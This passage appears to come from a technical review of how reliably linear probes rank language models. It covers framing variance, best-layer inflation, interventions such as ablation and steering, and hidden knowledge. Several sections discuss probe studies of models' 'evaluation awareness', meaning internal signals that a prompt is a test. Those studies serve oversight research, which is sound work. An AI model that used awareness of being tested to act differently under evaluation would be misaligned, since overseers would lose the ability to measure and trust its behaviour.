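reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf / k + σ²_mi / n + σ²_res / (kn)).

Here σ²_m is the variance of the models' true average scores, which is the signal. σ²_mf is the variance from the interaction between model and framing, σ²_mi is the variance from the interaction between model and items, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. A reliability near 1 means the models would rank in nearly the same order under new framings and items, and a reliability near 0 means the order depends almost entirely on the conditions.

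If the four variances are 4, 12, 1 and 3, the reliability with one framing and one batch of items is 4 / (4 + 12 + 1 + 3) = 0.20.

| Framings | Batches of items | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 12 + 1 + 3) | 0.20 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 / (4 + 12 + 0.08 + 0.25) | 0.24 |
| 12 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 1 + 1 + 0.25) | 0.64 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 / (4 + 1 + 0.08 + 0.02) | 0.78 |

Using twelve times as many items barely raises the reliability, because the 12 units of interaction with the framing are divided by the number of framings, k, and not by the number of items, n. With one framing, even unlimited items would raise the reliability only to 4 / 16, or 0.25. Using twelve framings reduces the interaction term to 1 and more than triples the reliability.

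Repeating the test with new items but the same framing would not reveal the problem. When the framing is fixed, its interaction with the models counts as a real difference between them, so the reliability for reproducing the ranking with that framing is (4 + 12) / 20 = 0.80. The same data give a reliability of 0.20 for reproducing it with another framing.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same problem with simulated data in which language models grade 120 short texts. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agree at 0.93, but the reliability of the grades is only 0.74 when other prompts and models count as equally acceptable. Five runs of that model and prompt raise reliability to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88.

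In the Qwen2.5 experiment on test awareness, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and items. With one framing and one batch of items, the reliability of the comparison between models was 0.018. By Noël's estimate, unlimited items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. The ratio of 0.018 to 0.021 implies a reliability of about 0.86 with the framing held fixed, so a researcher who never changed the wording would not notice the problem.

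A common target for reliability is 0.80. Adding framings alone could not reach it here, because the interaction with the items would remain. If the models differed as much as their published scores do, about nine framings would be enough. In a stricter analysis, which accounts for the 36 framings being combinations of only twelve texts, the number needed is 56 different test framings.

### Limits of the framing result

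The 0.8% comes from four models of one family, which is very little data for estimating variance between models. Noël repeated the experiment on two other families. The reliabilities below are for one framing and are calculated slightly differently, so Qwen2.5 has 0.012 here instead of 0.018.

| Family | Models | Correlation with size | Framings with a positive correlation | Share of variance due to the model | Reliability |
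|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

Changing the framing could reverse the trend with model size in all three families, but the model's 0.8% share doesn't apply to OLMo-2, where it was about sixteen times as large. Five in six framings also gave a positive trend in that family. It is reasonable to say that larger OLMo-2 models tend to score higher, although a result from a single framing would still be weak evidence for this.

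Another objection is that the 36 framings may be more varied than those researchers would use in practice. Both published correlations lie within the range these framings produced, so the range is not absurdly wide. But the framings were designed, not randomly sampled from what researchers write, and a narrower set would have produced a smaller interaction.

The 36 framings may not all measure the same thing. Kishore points out that a rewording that changes the concept is a different instrument. Comparing a supervised trial with a private chat partly contrasts surveillance with privacy, while comparing the same trial with an agent's unfinished job partly contrasts who is waiting for the result. Models could differ in how they encode these things, in which case some of the interaction between model and framing would reflect differences between the models instead of error.

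This defence supports the individual scores but not the general ranking. It justifies saying that the 7-billion-parameter model separates supervised trials from agents' jobs better than the smaller models do, but not that the larger model is more aware of being tested, because a different example of a test would have produced a different ranking.

### Format, tokens and unstated settings

Test prompts are often formatted differently from ordinary ones, and a probe may respond to the formatting. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages of similar length. When another model rewrote the chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, a probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in a formal, academic tone without the rigid format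 had almost no effect.

Training the probe on all four combinations of format and purpose reduced its error on the rewritten messages to 7.2%. The new probe also detected every conversational test prompt, while the old one had detected none. However, the conversational test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset and the conversational deployment prompts from another, so the probe may have learned to tell the datasets apart. The experiment also used only one model, so it could not test whether the correction would change a ranking.

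The choice of tokens can matter as much as the format. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. In the largest, a Nemotron model, probing the last token gave an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in the rest. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens gave about 0.3 in the middle and late layers, so the two kinds of prompt were separable there, but in the opposite direction from the one intended. A comparison that used only the last token in the middle layers would have ranked this model at the bottom.

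A good result on one dataset is also weak evidence of a good result on another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes for predicting when a model would emit a particular marker. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median over four benchmarks was 0.485.

Papers omit some choices that strongly affect results. Noël wrote twelve versions of the published procedure, all consistent with its description, that differed in details such as which layers to search and which tokens to leave out of the average. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. Changing the invisible line-ending characters in the prompt file once reversed the sign of a main result.

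### What choosing the best layer adds

Reporting only the best layer's score inflates the result, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose a probe with no information is tested on 400 prompts, half of each kind. At one layer, its AUROC will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.02 through chance. The largest difference will typically be about 0.05 across ten independent layers, and about 0.07 across forty. When a score on either side of 0.5 counts as success, all of these differences look like a small amount of test awareness.

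Reporting each model's best layer favours deeper models, because they have more chances to get a high score by luck. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so there are fewer independent chances than layers. In this example, B's 32 layers would give it an advantage of at most about 0.01 over A, which has 12. Choosing the layer on one set of items and scoring the probe on another easily avoids inflating the scores.

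Noël estimated this inflation for the 15 models from 2025. It made up about 30% of the typical score but was nearly the same for small and large models. Subtracting it therefore lowered the correlation with size only from 0.600 to 0.561. If the 15 models were independent, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Models from the same family are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

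The 2025 trend therefore holds after this correction. It has not been tested with a stricter control, because Noël could apply that control to only four of the Qwen models in Manek's study. This control rebuilds each probe direction after randomly swapping which answer to each question counts as the "test" answer. The new direction has no consistent meaning, yet at its best layer it reached between 70% and 116% of the published score.

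Meaningless directions score this well because the two kinds of prompt are easy to tell apart. The prompts labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Almost any direction in activation space picks up some of that difference, and searching for the best layer raises the score further.

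The location of the best layer is even less certain than the score. AUROC often changes little from layer to layer near its peak, so small changes in the data can move the peak a long way. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network's depth, and in one case across 83%. A single best layer per model therefore can't establish Manek's main conclusion, that test awareness peaks in late layers in small models and in early layers in large ones, though the peak may shift with size.

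### DNA models: a ranking that mostly holds

Rankings by probe accuracy can be more stable than this. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) compared 40 genomic models, which learn from DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. They trained linear probes for 100 tasks, such as recognising the stretches of DNA that switch genes on, and scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

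Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer of 256 units were also trained for 11 of the models and 13 of the tasks. The table gives each model's average over the 13 tasks.

| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| GENERator-Eukaryote-3B | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| GENERator-Eukaryote-1.2B | 0.579 | 0.595 |
| LucaOne | 0.573 | 0.600 |
| GenomeOcean-4B | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Omni-DNA-1B | 0.550 | 0.542 |
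| GenomeOcean-500M | 0.536 | 0.535 |
| GENA-LM-Large-T2T | 0.530 | 0.535 |
| MutBERT | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| NT-v2-50M-MS | 0.511 | 0.521 |
| GROVER | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| HyenaDNA-Large-1M | 0.427 | 0.479 |

The same five models lead with linear and nonlinear probes, but the second and third trade places, although Ledneva and colleagues describe the top five positions as identical. The eighth and ninth models also swap, as do the last two. The rank correlation is still 0.973, and two of the three swaps involve models that were almost tied. In the other swap, HyenaDNA gained 0.052 from the nonlinear probe and overtook a model that had been well ahead of it.

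Averaging over 13 tasks makes the ranking of models depend much less on the kind of probe. On single tasks, the rank correlation between the two kinds of probe had a median of 0.855, but it was 0.391 on one task and slightly negative on another, where the models scored almost the same. A researcher who used only one of those two tasks could have concluded that the ranking depends entirely on the choice of probe.

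The strength of the penalty on large probe weights affected the ranking more. Ledneva and colleagues tried five strengths in their linear probes. With all the training data, the rank correlation between the model rankings at two strengths averaged 0.766 and fell as low as 0.436. LucaOne's score varied from 0.415 to 0.614, enough to move it from last place to first if the other models kept their scores in the table. Choosing the penalty separately for each model on validation data would be fairer than using one value for all.

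Even in this relatively stable case, the best representation also depended on how many labels were available. With only about ten labelled examples per task instead of the full data, a different model came first in 8 of the 13 groups of tasks.

### Image models: a ranking that reverses

Adding a single hidden layer to the probe is a modest change of readout. Fine-tuning is a much larger change because it continues to train the network itself on the labelled task. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that fine-tuning can reverse a ranking of computer vision models.

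A masked autoencoder learns by filling in the hidden three quarters of each image. MoCo v3, the main model compared with it here, uses contrastive training, which teaches it to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same picture and different activations to different pictures. The table shows accuracy at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, for two sizes of the same architecture.

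| Size | Training method | Linear probe | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Masked autoencoder | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| Base | MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| Large | Masked autoencoder | 75.8% | 85.9% |
| Large | MoCo v3 | 77.6% | 84.1% |

MoCo v3 scores higher with linear probes but lower after fine-tuning at both model sizes. Its linear-probe lead at the smaller size is 8.7 points. Width and depth can't explain the reversal, because the two models compared at each size have the same architecture.

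The masked autoencoder seems to hold much of the relevant information in a form that a weighted sum can't use. In a shorter training run of the large model, a linear probe reached 73.5% accuracy, and fine-tuning only the last of the model's 24 blocks raised this to 81.0%. Contrastive training instead pushes pictures of similar things towards similar activations, which is close to what a linear probe needs.

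Fine-tuning changes the network, so it measures what the network can learn as well as what its activations already contain. The linear probe result is more useful for searching a photo collection with frozen activations, and the fine-tuning result for training a classifier. Ledneva and colleagues leave open whether their ranking of DNA models would hold after fine-tuning, and the results for image models are a reason not to assume it would.

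### When to expect a stable ranking

The DNA and test-awareness results differ most clearly in the size of the gaps between models. The best and worst DNA models were 0.178 apart with linear probes, and switching to a nonlinear probe changed a typical model's score by about 0.01. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the models' average scores over all 36 framings differed by 0.023, while a change of framing moved the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.130 to 0.217. A ranking can't be stable when changing the conditions shifts scores by more than the gaps between models.

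The source of the labels also matters. Whether a stretch of DNA switches on a gene doesn't depend on how the experimenter words a question, and the DNA probes were trained and tested on the same kind of data. For test awareness, the experimenter has to invent the examples, and the probe then has to work on prompts of a different kind. Probing for truth is an intermediate case, since the facts are fixed but the sentences and instructions are not.

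A drastic change of readout can reverse a ranking even when the gaps between models are large and the labels are fixed, as happened with the image models. A ranking is more likely to hold when the models learned in similar ways or when the new readout is close to the old one.

A practical way to test the ranking of A and B is to repeat the comparison under several framings and treat each framing as one observation. Suppose B leads by an average of 5 points over nine framings, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error is 6 / √9 = 2 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 9.6, so B probably leads under framings of this kind in general. If the standard deviation were 12 points, the interval would run from −4.2 to 14.2, and it would be unclear which model ranks first, however many statements the experiment used.

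## Intervention experiments: whether the model uses what the probe finds

B could have higher probe accuracy under every framing, layer and kind of probe, yet never use the information behind that lead. To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the model's activations while it runs and check whether its output changes as it would if the model used that information.

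### Removing, patching and steering

Suppose a model is judging whether a statement is true. Let h be the activation vector that the probe reads, and let ŵ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1.

To remove the direction, the experimenter replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

and lets the remaining layers run on h′. The probe now gives every statement the same score. If the model relied on this component, its judgements should get worse, and by more than after the removal of a random direction.

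Patching needs two inputs, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France". The experimenter saves the activations at one layer and token of the Paris run and inserts them at the same layer and token of the Lyon run. If the model uses the information in those activations, its answer about Lyon should move towards "true". But a whole activation vector encodes many properties, so this shift doesn't show that the model used truth rather than another property. Swapping only the component along ŵ is a more specific test.

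Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state, h′ = h + λŵ. If the model uses the direction as a signal of truth, a positive λ should make it answer "true" more often and a negative λ "false". Suppose the later layers measure truth as u · h, where u, like ŵ, has length 1. Steering then changes that value by λ(u · ŵ), which is λ times the cosine of the angle between u and ŵ. A probe can separate true from false statements along a ŵ that is almost at right angles to u, and steering along it will then barely change the model's answers.

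Edits of this kind changed the moves of Othello and chess models, at least in the middle layers. Results for other models are more mixed.

### The first tests, 2020 to 2022

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) controlled the training data instead of editing activations. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the task, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense was useless for choosing the answer. A tense probe on one of these networks still scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% on a network of the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary examples. Guessing would score 50%.

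Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When a network of the same design started from random word vectors, its probe score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The experiment produced two networks with the same probe accuracy, although tense could help only one of them with its task. It did not test whether that network used tense.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's representations. Removing one direction is rarely enough to remove a property, so they trained a linear probe, removed its directions, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT's output layer could still identify words. Without any removal, it scored 94%.

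| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
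| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information from the model's representations didn't hurt its performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt performance (p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy doesn't show what information a model uses.

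The correlation is weak evidence for this, because removing 738 of 768 directions would do severe damage almost regardless of what they encoded. If we count only the damage beyond what removing random directions causes, grammatical relations drop from first place to fourth and the rank correlation rises to 0.58. With only six properties, neither correlation can be distinguished from chance. The phrase boundary results are better evidence, although they concern only the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one point.

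Removing a probe's direction can also remove information other than the target concept. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma consider a classifier that predicts people's professions from data in which profession correlates with gender. They prove that a gender probe will often put weight on profession features, even when gender features alone would make it perfectly accurate, because doing so moves its boundary further from the nearest examples. Removing the probe's direction then damages the profession features.

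To test this, they trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a property, so the classifiers could not be using it. Repeatedly removing the property should not have lowered their accuracy. But whenever the property correlated with the task, accuracy fell to chance on a sentence-comparison task and below 60% on two tasks with Twitter posts. A researcher applying amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers used the property.

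One control in *Amnesic Probing* can detect this error. After removing a property, Elazar and colleagues restored it as an explicit label and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited BERT's representation of whether a subject is singular or plural. They used separately trained probes to check that each edit changed this property and left another one unchanged. No method did both well at every layer, but replacing the property, by turning singular into plural, was far more reliable than removing it. The more reliable edits also changed BERT's choice of verb more, so a poor edit can make a model seem to ignore information that it uses.

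### A vision model that counts

A network can use information in a different place from where a probe can decode it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision model to count one to ten objects, which it did without error. The model splits an image into patches, represents each patch as a token, and produces its answer from an additional summary token.

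One experiment used an image of two objects and a copy with one object deleted. Activations for the object that appears in both images were copied from the model's run on the first image into its run on the second. Doing this at the middle layers changed the model's answer from one to two, although a probe on object tokens predicted the count poorly there. In the final layers, the probe's accuracy on object tokens passed 90%, but patching them no longer affected the answer. For the summary token, the probe's accuracy passed 90% in the middle layers, but patching affected the answer only in the final layers.

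The patches moved whole vectors, so the middle-layer object tokens may carry something cruder than a count, such as a sign that other objects exist. With four objects, patching never restored the full count, which fits this explanation. The final-layer result occurs because information in an object token can affect the answer only if a later layer moves it to the summary token, and by then few layers remain. Comparing two such models by probes on their final object tokens would therefore compare information that has little remaining effect on their answers.

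### Truth features in Gemma-2-9B

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) divided a truth probe's direction into smaller parts. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge statements incorrectly, and the probe, reading layer 20, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They took 16,384 candidate features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned features.

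The researchers ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing an equal number that ranked high only on the probe ranking changed the answer for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% for features high on both rankings and 8.5% for those high only on the probe ranking.

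The results show a less sharp split than the title suggests. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model's output depends on it. Removing 16 features changed 17.6% of answers when they were chosen by how much each contributed to the probe's readings on real statements, taking into account how strongly the feature was active. The features that contribute most to the probe's readings therefore also affect the model's answers, and choosing features by their alignment alone was misleading.

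It is less clear that the model was using these features as information about truth. In a test on 800 statements, it answered "True" to 89% of them before any edit. Removing the features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", so the edit may only have weakened a tendency to answer "True".

### Does removing one direction test anything?

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that removing a single direction can't show whether a model needs the information a probe finds there. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The model's performance collapses if its later layers read the first copy and doesn't change if they read the second, but y is still present in both cases.

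Jiang trained small networks of five designs on tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd. After Jiang removed one direction from the networks' internal representations, new probes were as accurate as the original ones in almost every case. On two of the tasks, this removal reduced the networks' own accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal, as in amnesic probing, reduced their accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and design. Random removals of the same size reduced it by at most 4%.

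The argument is right that an unchanged output doesn't show that the model makes no use of a property if a new probe can still decode it. But it is wrong to dismiss large drops too. In the example with two copies, a large drop shows that the model uses the first copy, even though the information was still available in the second.

Repeated removal has its own problems. In an LSTM, new probes still scored 86% after 100 removals, so the information was again still there, even though the network had lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy. Most of these tests also removed the answer the network had to give, at its last layer. The output step there works much like a linear probe, so it would be expected to fail. These tests are therefore weaker evidence about a property such as truth in a middle layer. In one run of a Mamba network, a new probe scored only 51.4%, close to chance, but the network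 still solved the task, perhaps by reading the answer nonlinearly.

### When the probe is at fault

An unsuccessful edit can also come from the way the experimenter fitted the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, examine linear regression with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. If the activations are expressed along their independent directions of variation, the weight on each direction is

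w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, λ is 0. A direction that hardly varies then gets a huge weight if it has even a tiny covariance with the target, and the model may ignore that direction completely. The penalty keeps the denominator from getting too small.

Researchers tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the direction a probe finds for birth year, using data on 8,000 people. For each pair of people, they swapped the component along that direction and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to the other person's. Distributed alignment search, the last method in the table, finds a direction by optimising the result of the swap itself.

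| Direction | R² on the fitted data | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | 0.93 | 13.7 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.75 | 7.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.31 | 6.4 |

The error with no intervention was 13.7, so the direction that fitted the data best had no effect. The direction that fitted worst had the largest effect. Overfitting explains part of the first R², since 4,096 weights fitted to 8,000 random numbers would reach an R² of about 0.51. It can't explain the results of a second experiment, on a tiny transformer, because the data included every possible input. The unpenalised probe was again the most accurate, but its directions were almost at right angles to the directions that worked for intervention.

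If steering works in model A but fails in model B, model B may use the information just as much but have a worse probe direction. This is more likely in a wider model, because it has more directions along which its activations vary little.

### Equal probe accuracy, unequal use

Marks and Tegmark found that two models can have the same probe accuracy but respond differently to intervention. Their mass-mean probes trained on number comparisons classified 97% of statements about Spanish translations correctly in both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. They then steered the models along several probe directions while the models judged such statements. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the edit changed the answer as much as changing the statement's truth value would.

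| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Cities, negated cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
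| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the first row, the larger model appears to use truth about twice as much as the smaller one. In the third row, which differs only in the training statements, the models are equal. The 13B model evidently does use a truth direction, but number comparisons are a poor way to find it. A ranking of models by use can therefore depend on the probe as much as a ranking by accuracy does.

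The probes in the last row learned to separate likely from unlikely nonfactual text, yet steering along their directions also changed judgements of truth, so part of the steering effect may not be specific to truth.

No single type of probe always finds the most effective direction. Mass-mean directions worked far better than logistic regression directions in the 13B model. But in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 48 combinations of model and dataset, the difference between class averages had the weakest effect of the directions compared.

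### What a measure of use across models would need

Nobody seems to have built a measure that could rank A and B by how much they use a property, although most of the components for one exist. The nearest attempt, Xun's *Lagged Coupling* (2026), tested six Pythia language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every case. Steering along the same directions had an effect distinguishable from that of random directions in only 5 of the 48 cases, when about two would be expected by chance, and in four of those five it pushed the answer the wrong way. Xun concludes that information becomes readable long before it affects behaviour, and that this gap doesn't close in larger models.

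This is hard to accept as a comparison because the relative size of the push varied. Xun's standard push had length 1 in every model. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the component along the probe's direction was 0.038 early in training and 2.16 at the end, so the same push was 26 times the typical size early on and less than half of it at the end. Xun also tried other strengths and found no response, which makes it less likely that the push was too small. But the directions came from probes and may have had the fault that Emneby and colleagues describe.

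Emneby and colleagues swapped in the value from another input, which changes each model's representation by an amount that occurs naturally. The effect must then be compared with the effect of changing the input itself. In an invented example, replacing a true statement with a false one lowers the log-odds of "true" by 4 in model A and by 8 in model B. Swapping only the truth component lowers them by 3 in A and by 4 in B. The swap has a larger raw effect in B, but the component accounts for 75% of A's response and only 50% of B's.

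*CausalGym* (2024) scores edits by how far they shift a model's choice between words. With directions found by distributed alignment search, the best scores were 1.63 for a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, 3.83 for one with 31 million and 5.57 for one with 70 million. The larger models may use grammatical information more, or they may already have stronger preferences between the words before any edit. A suitable penalty raised the score of probe directions in the smallest model from 0.85 to 1.18, which also supports using penalties.

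The measure would have to search each model's layers for the largest effect, because the layer with the best probe is often the wrong place to intervene. Jiang fine-tuned a 24-layer Mamba model to track how deeply brackets are nested. The probe was most accurate at the last layer, at 99.0%, but removing its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by 0.7 points. The same kind of edit four layers earlier lowered it by 46 points. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was perfect at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, so its accuracy could not show where an intervention would work.

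Finally, researchers need to check that the edit did the same thing in both models. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) checks this for Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M with separate probes, much as Canby and colleagues did for BERT. The output must also have room to change in either direction. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the model gave no truthful answers in the condition tested, so steering could have shown an effect in only one direction.

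Optimising the direction for its effect on the output would avoid penalising a model for a bad probe, but a large effect might then show only that the model can respond to the edit, not that it ordinarily uses the information. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues, who found that an edit can change the output through a normally inactive pathway.

### Unused information may still be available

An intervention tests whether a model uses information on one task under one prompt, so concluding that the information is unused requires testing several tasks and prompts. Even then, the information may matter later, because the model might start to use it after further training.

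Some evidence suggests that training can draw on such information. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a language model as it learned the identifier codes of medical terms. The best predictor of how quickly it learned a code was latent knowledge, meaning information that it already had but did not reliably produce. This result does not establish whether a linear probe's score would also predict learning speed.

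But availability needs a limit, because an untrained network's activations also determine its input text, so with enough training almost any information in the text becomes available. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes training that elicits an ability the model already has from training that teaches a new one, and notes that accuracy rises with more data in both cases. Eliciting a latent ability may take very little data, so a fair test of availability would give A and B the same small number of examples and compare how much they improve.

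A probe gives some evidence of whether a model could be trained to use a property, since its score shows what one added linear layer can do with 2,000 labels. The score is a less reliable guide to what the model could do after fine-tuning, which reversed the ranking of the image models. Canby and colleagues treat whether training could make a model use a property as a separate question from whether the model uses it now. If B leads on the probe but only A's answers respond to well-checked edits, B may be the better model to build on, but the evidence of using what the probe found is for A.

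## Probe accuracy against the model's own answers

A simpler check than editing activations is to ask both models the questions and compare their answers with the probe scores. If model B has the higher probe score and also answers more questions correctly, the two kinds of evidence agree. If B has the higher probe score but A answers more questions correctly, B may encode some correct answers that it doesn't output, or part of its probe score may come from something else.

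### Hidden knowledge

Probe accuracy and answer accuracy are hard to compare directly. A truth probe judges one statement at a time and scores 50% by guessing, while a model answering an open question has to produce the right name out of thousands. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put both on one scale. For each question they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one, and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

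K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, although the experiments used only one wording per question. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin too large to be chance.

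K resembles an AUROC calculated separately for each question. A probe that only detects which questions a model finds easy could score well across a whole dataset, but it couldn't identify the correct answer in a pair, because both answers belong to the same question.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates were two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The table shows four ways of scoring them with Gemma-2-9B.

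| Score | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of calling the answer correct when asked | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Linear probe | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

### Three models and the facts they never produced

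Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 1,700 questions each. They chose questions whose answers were spouses, manufacturers, record labels or authors, because such answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one from the dataset if it was not among them. Another language model marked the answers, and its marking was more than 99% accurate in a manual check of 1,080 answers.

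The probe gave a higher K than all three external scores for every model and every kind of fact. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's, as 0.7 is to 0.5. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral. Asking the model whether an answer was correct always worked better than the other two external scores. It worked especially well in Llama, which is why Llama's gap is so small.

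For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model had also never produced the correct answer in other words and gave the dataset's wording a probability below 1%.

The models rank differently when a probe chooses the answer. In the table, the first column of scores is for the answer a model gives when it always takes the most probable next token. The next two columns are for the answer the probe scores highest, first among the sampled answers and then among the same answers with the correct one added. The last column is the share of questions for which the samples included a correct answer.

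| Model | Own answer | Probe's choice | Probe's choice, correct answer added | Correct answer among samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.1% | 25.4% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% | 38.9% |

Gemma ranks first in the first column, where probes are scored against each model's own answers, and last in the third. Its lead over Llama in the first column could be chance. But it leads Mistral there by about 2.8 standard errors and trails it in the third column by about 4.0, so the order of these two models reverses.

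This doesn't show that Mistral knows more of the facts, because each probe had to choose from its own model's answers. Gemma's samples included a correct answer most often, but a randomly chosen sample from Gemma was correct least often (11.3%, against 12.3% for Mistral and 16.4% for Llama). Gemma's answers were probably more varied, so its probe had to rank the correct answer above more wrong ones. Giving all three models the same list of candidate answers would remove this difference.

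The size of the gap also doesn't indicate how much knowledge a model has. Gemma had the largest gap but gained the least when the probe chose its answers. A relative gap can be large because the probe does well or because the model's external scores are low, so ranking models by it would partly favor those with low external scores.

### What the probe learned from its labels

The main objection to these results is that the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, while the model was given no labelled examples. Some of the accuracy gap may therefore come from what the probe learned from the labels rather than from knowledge already in the model.

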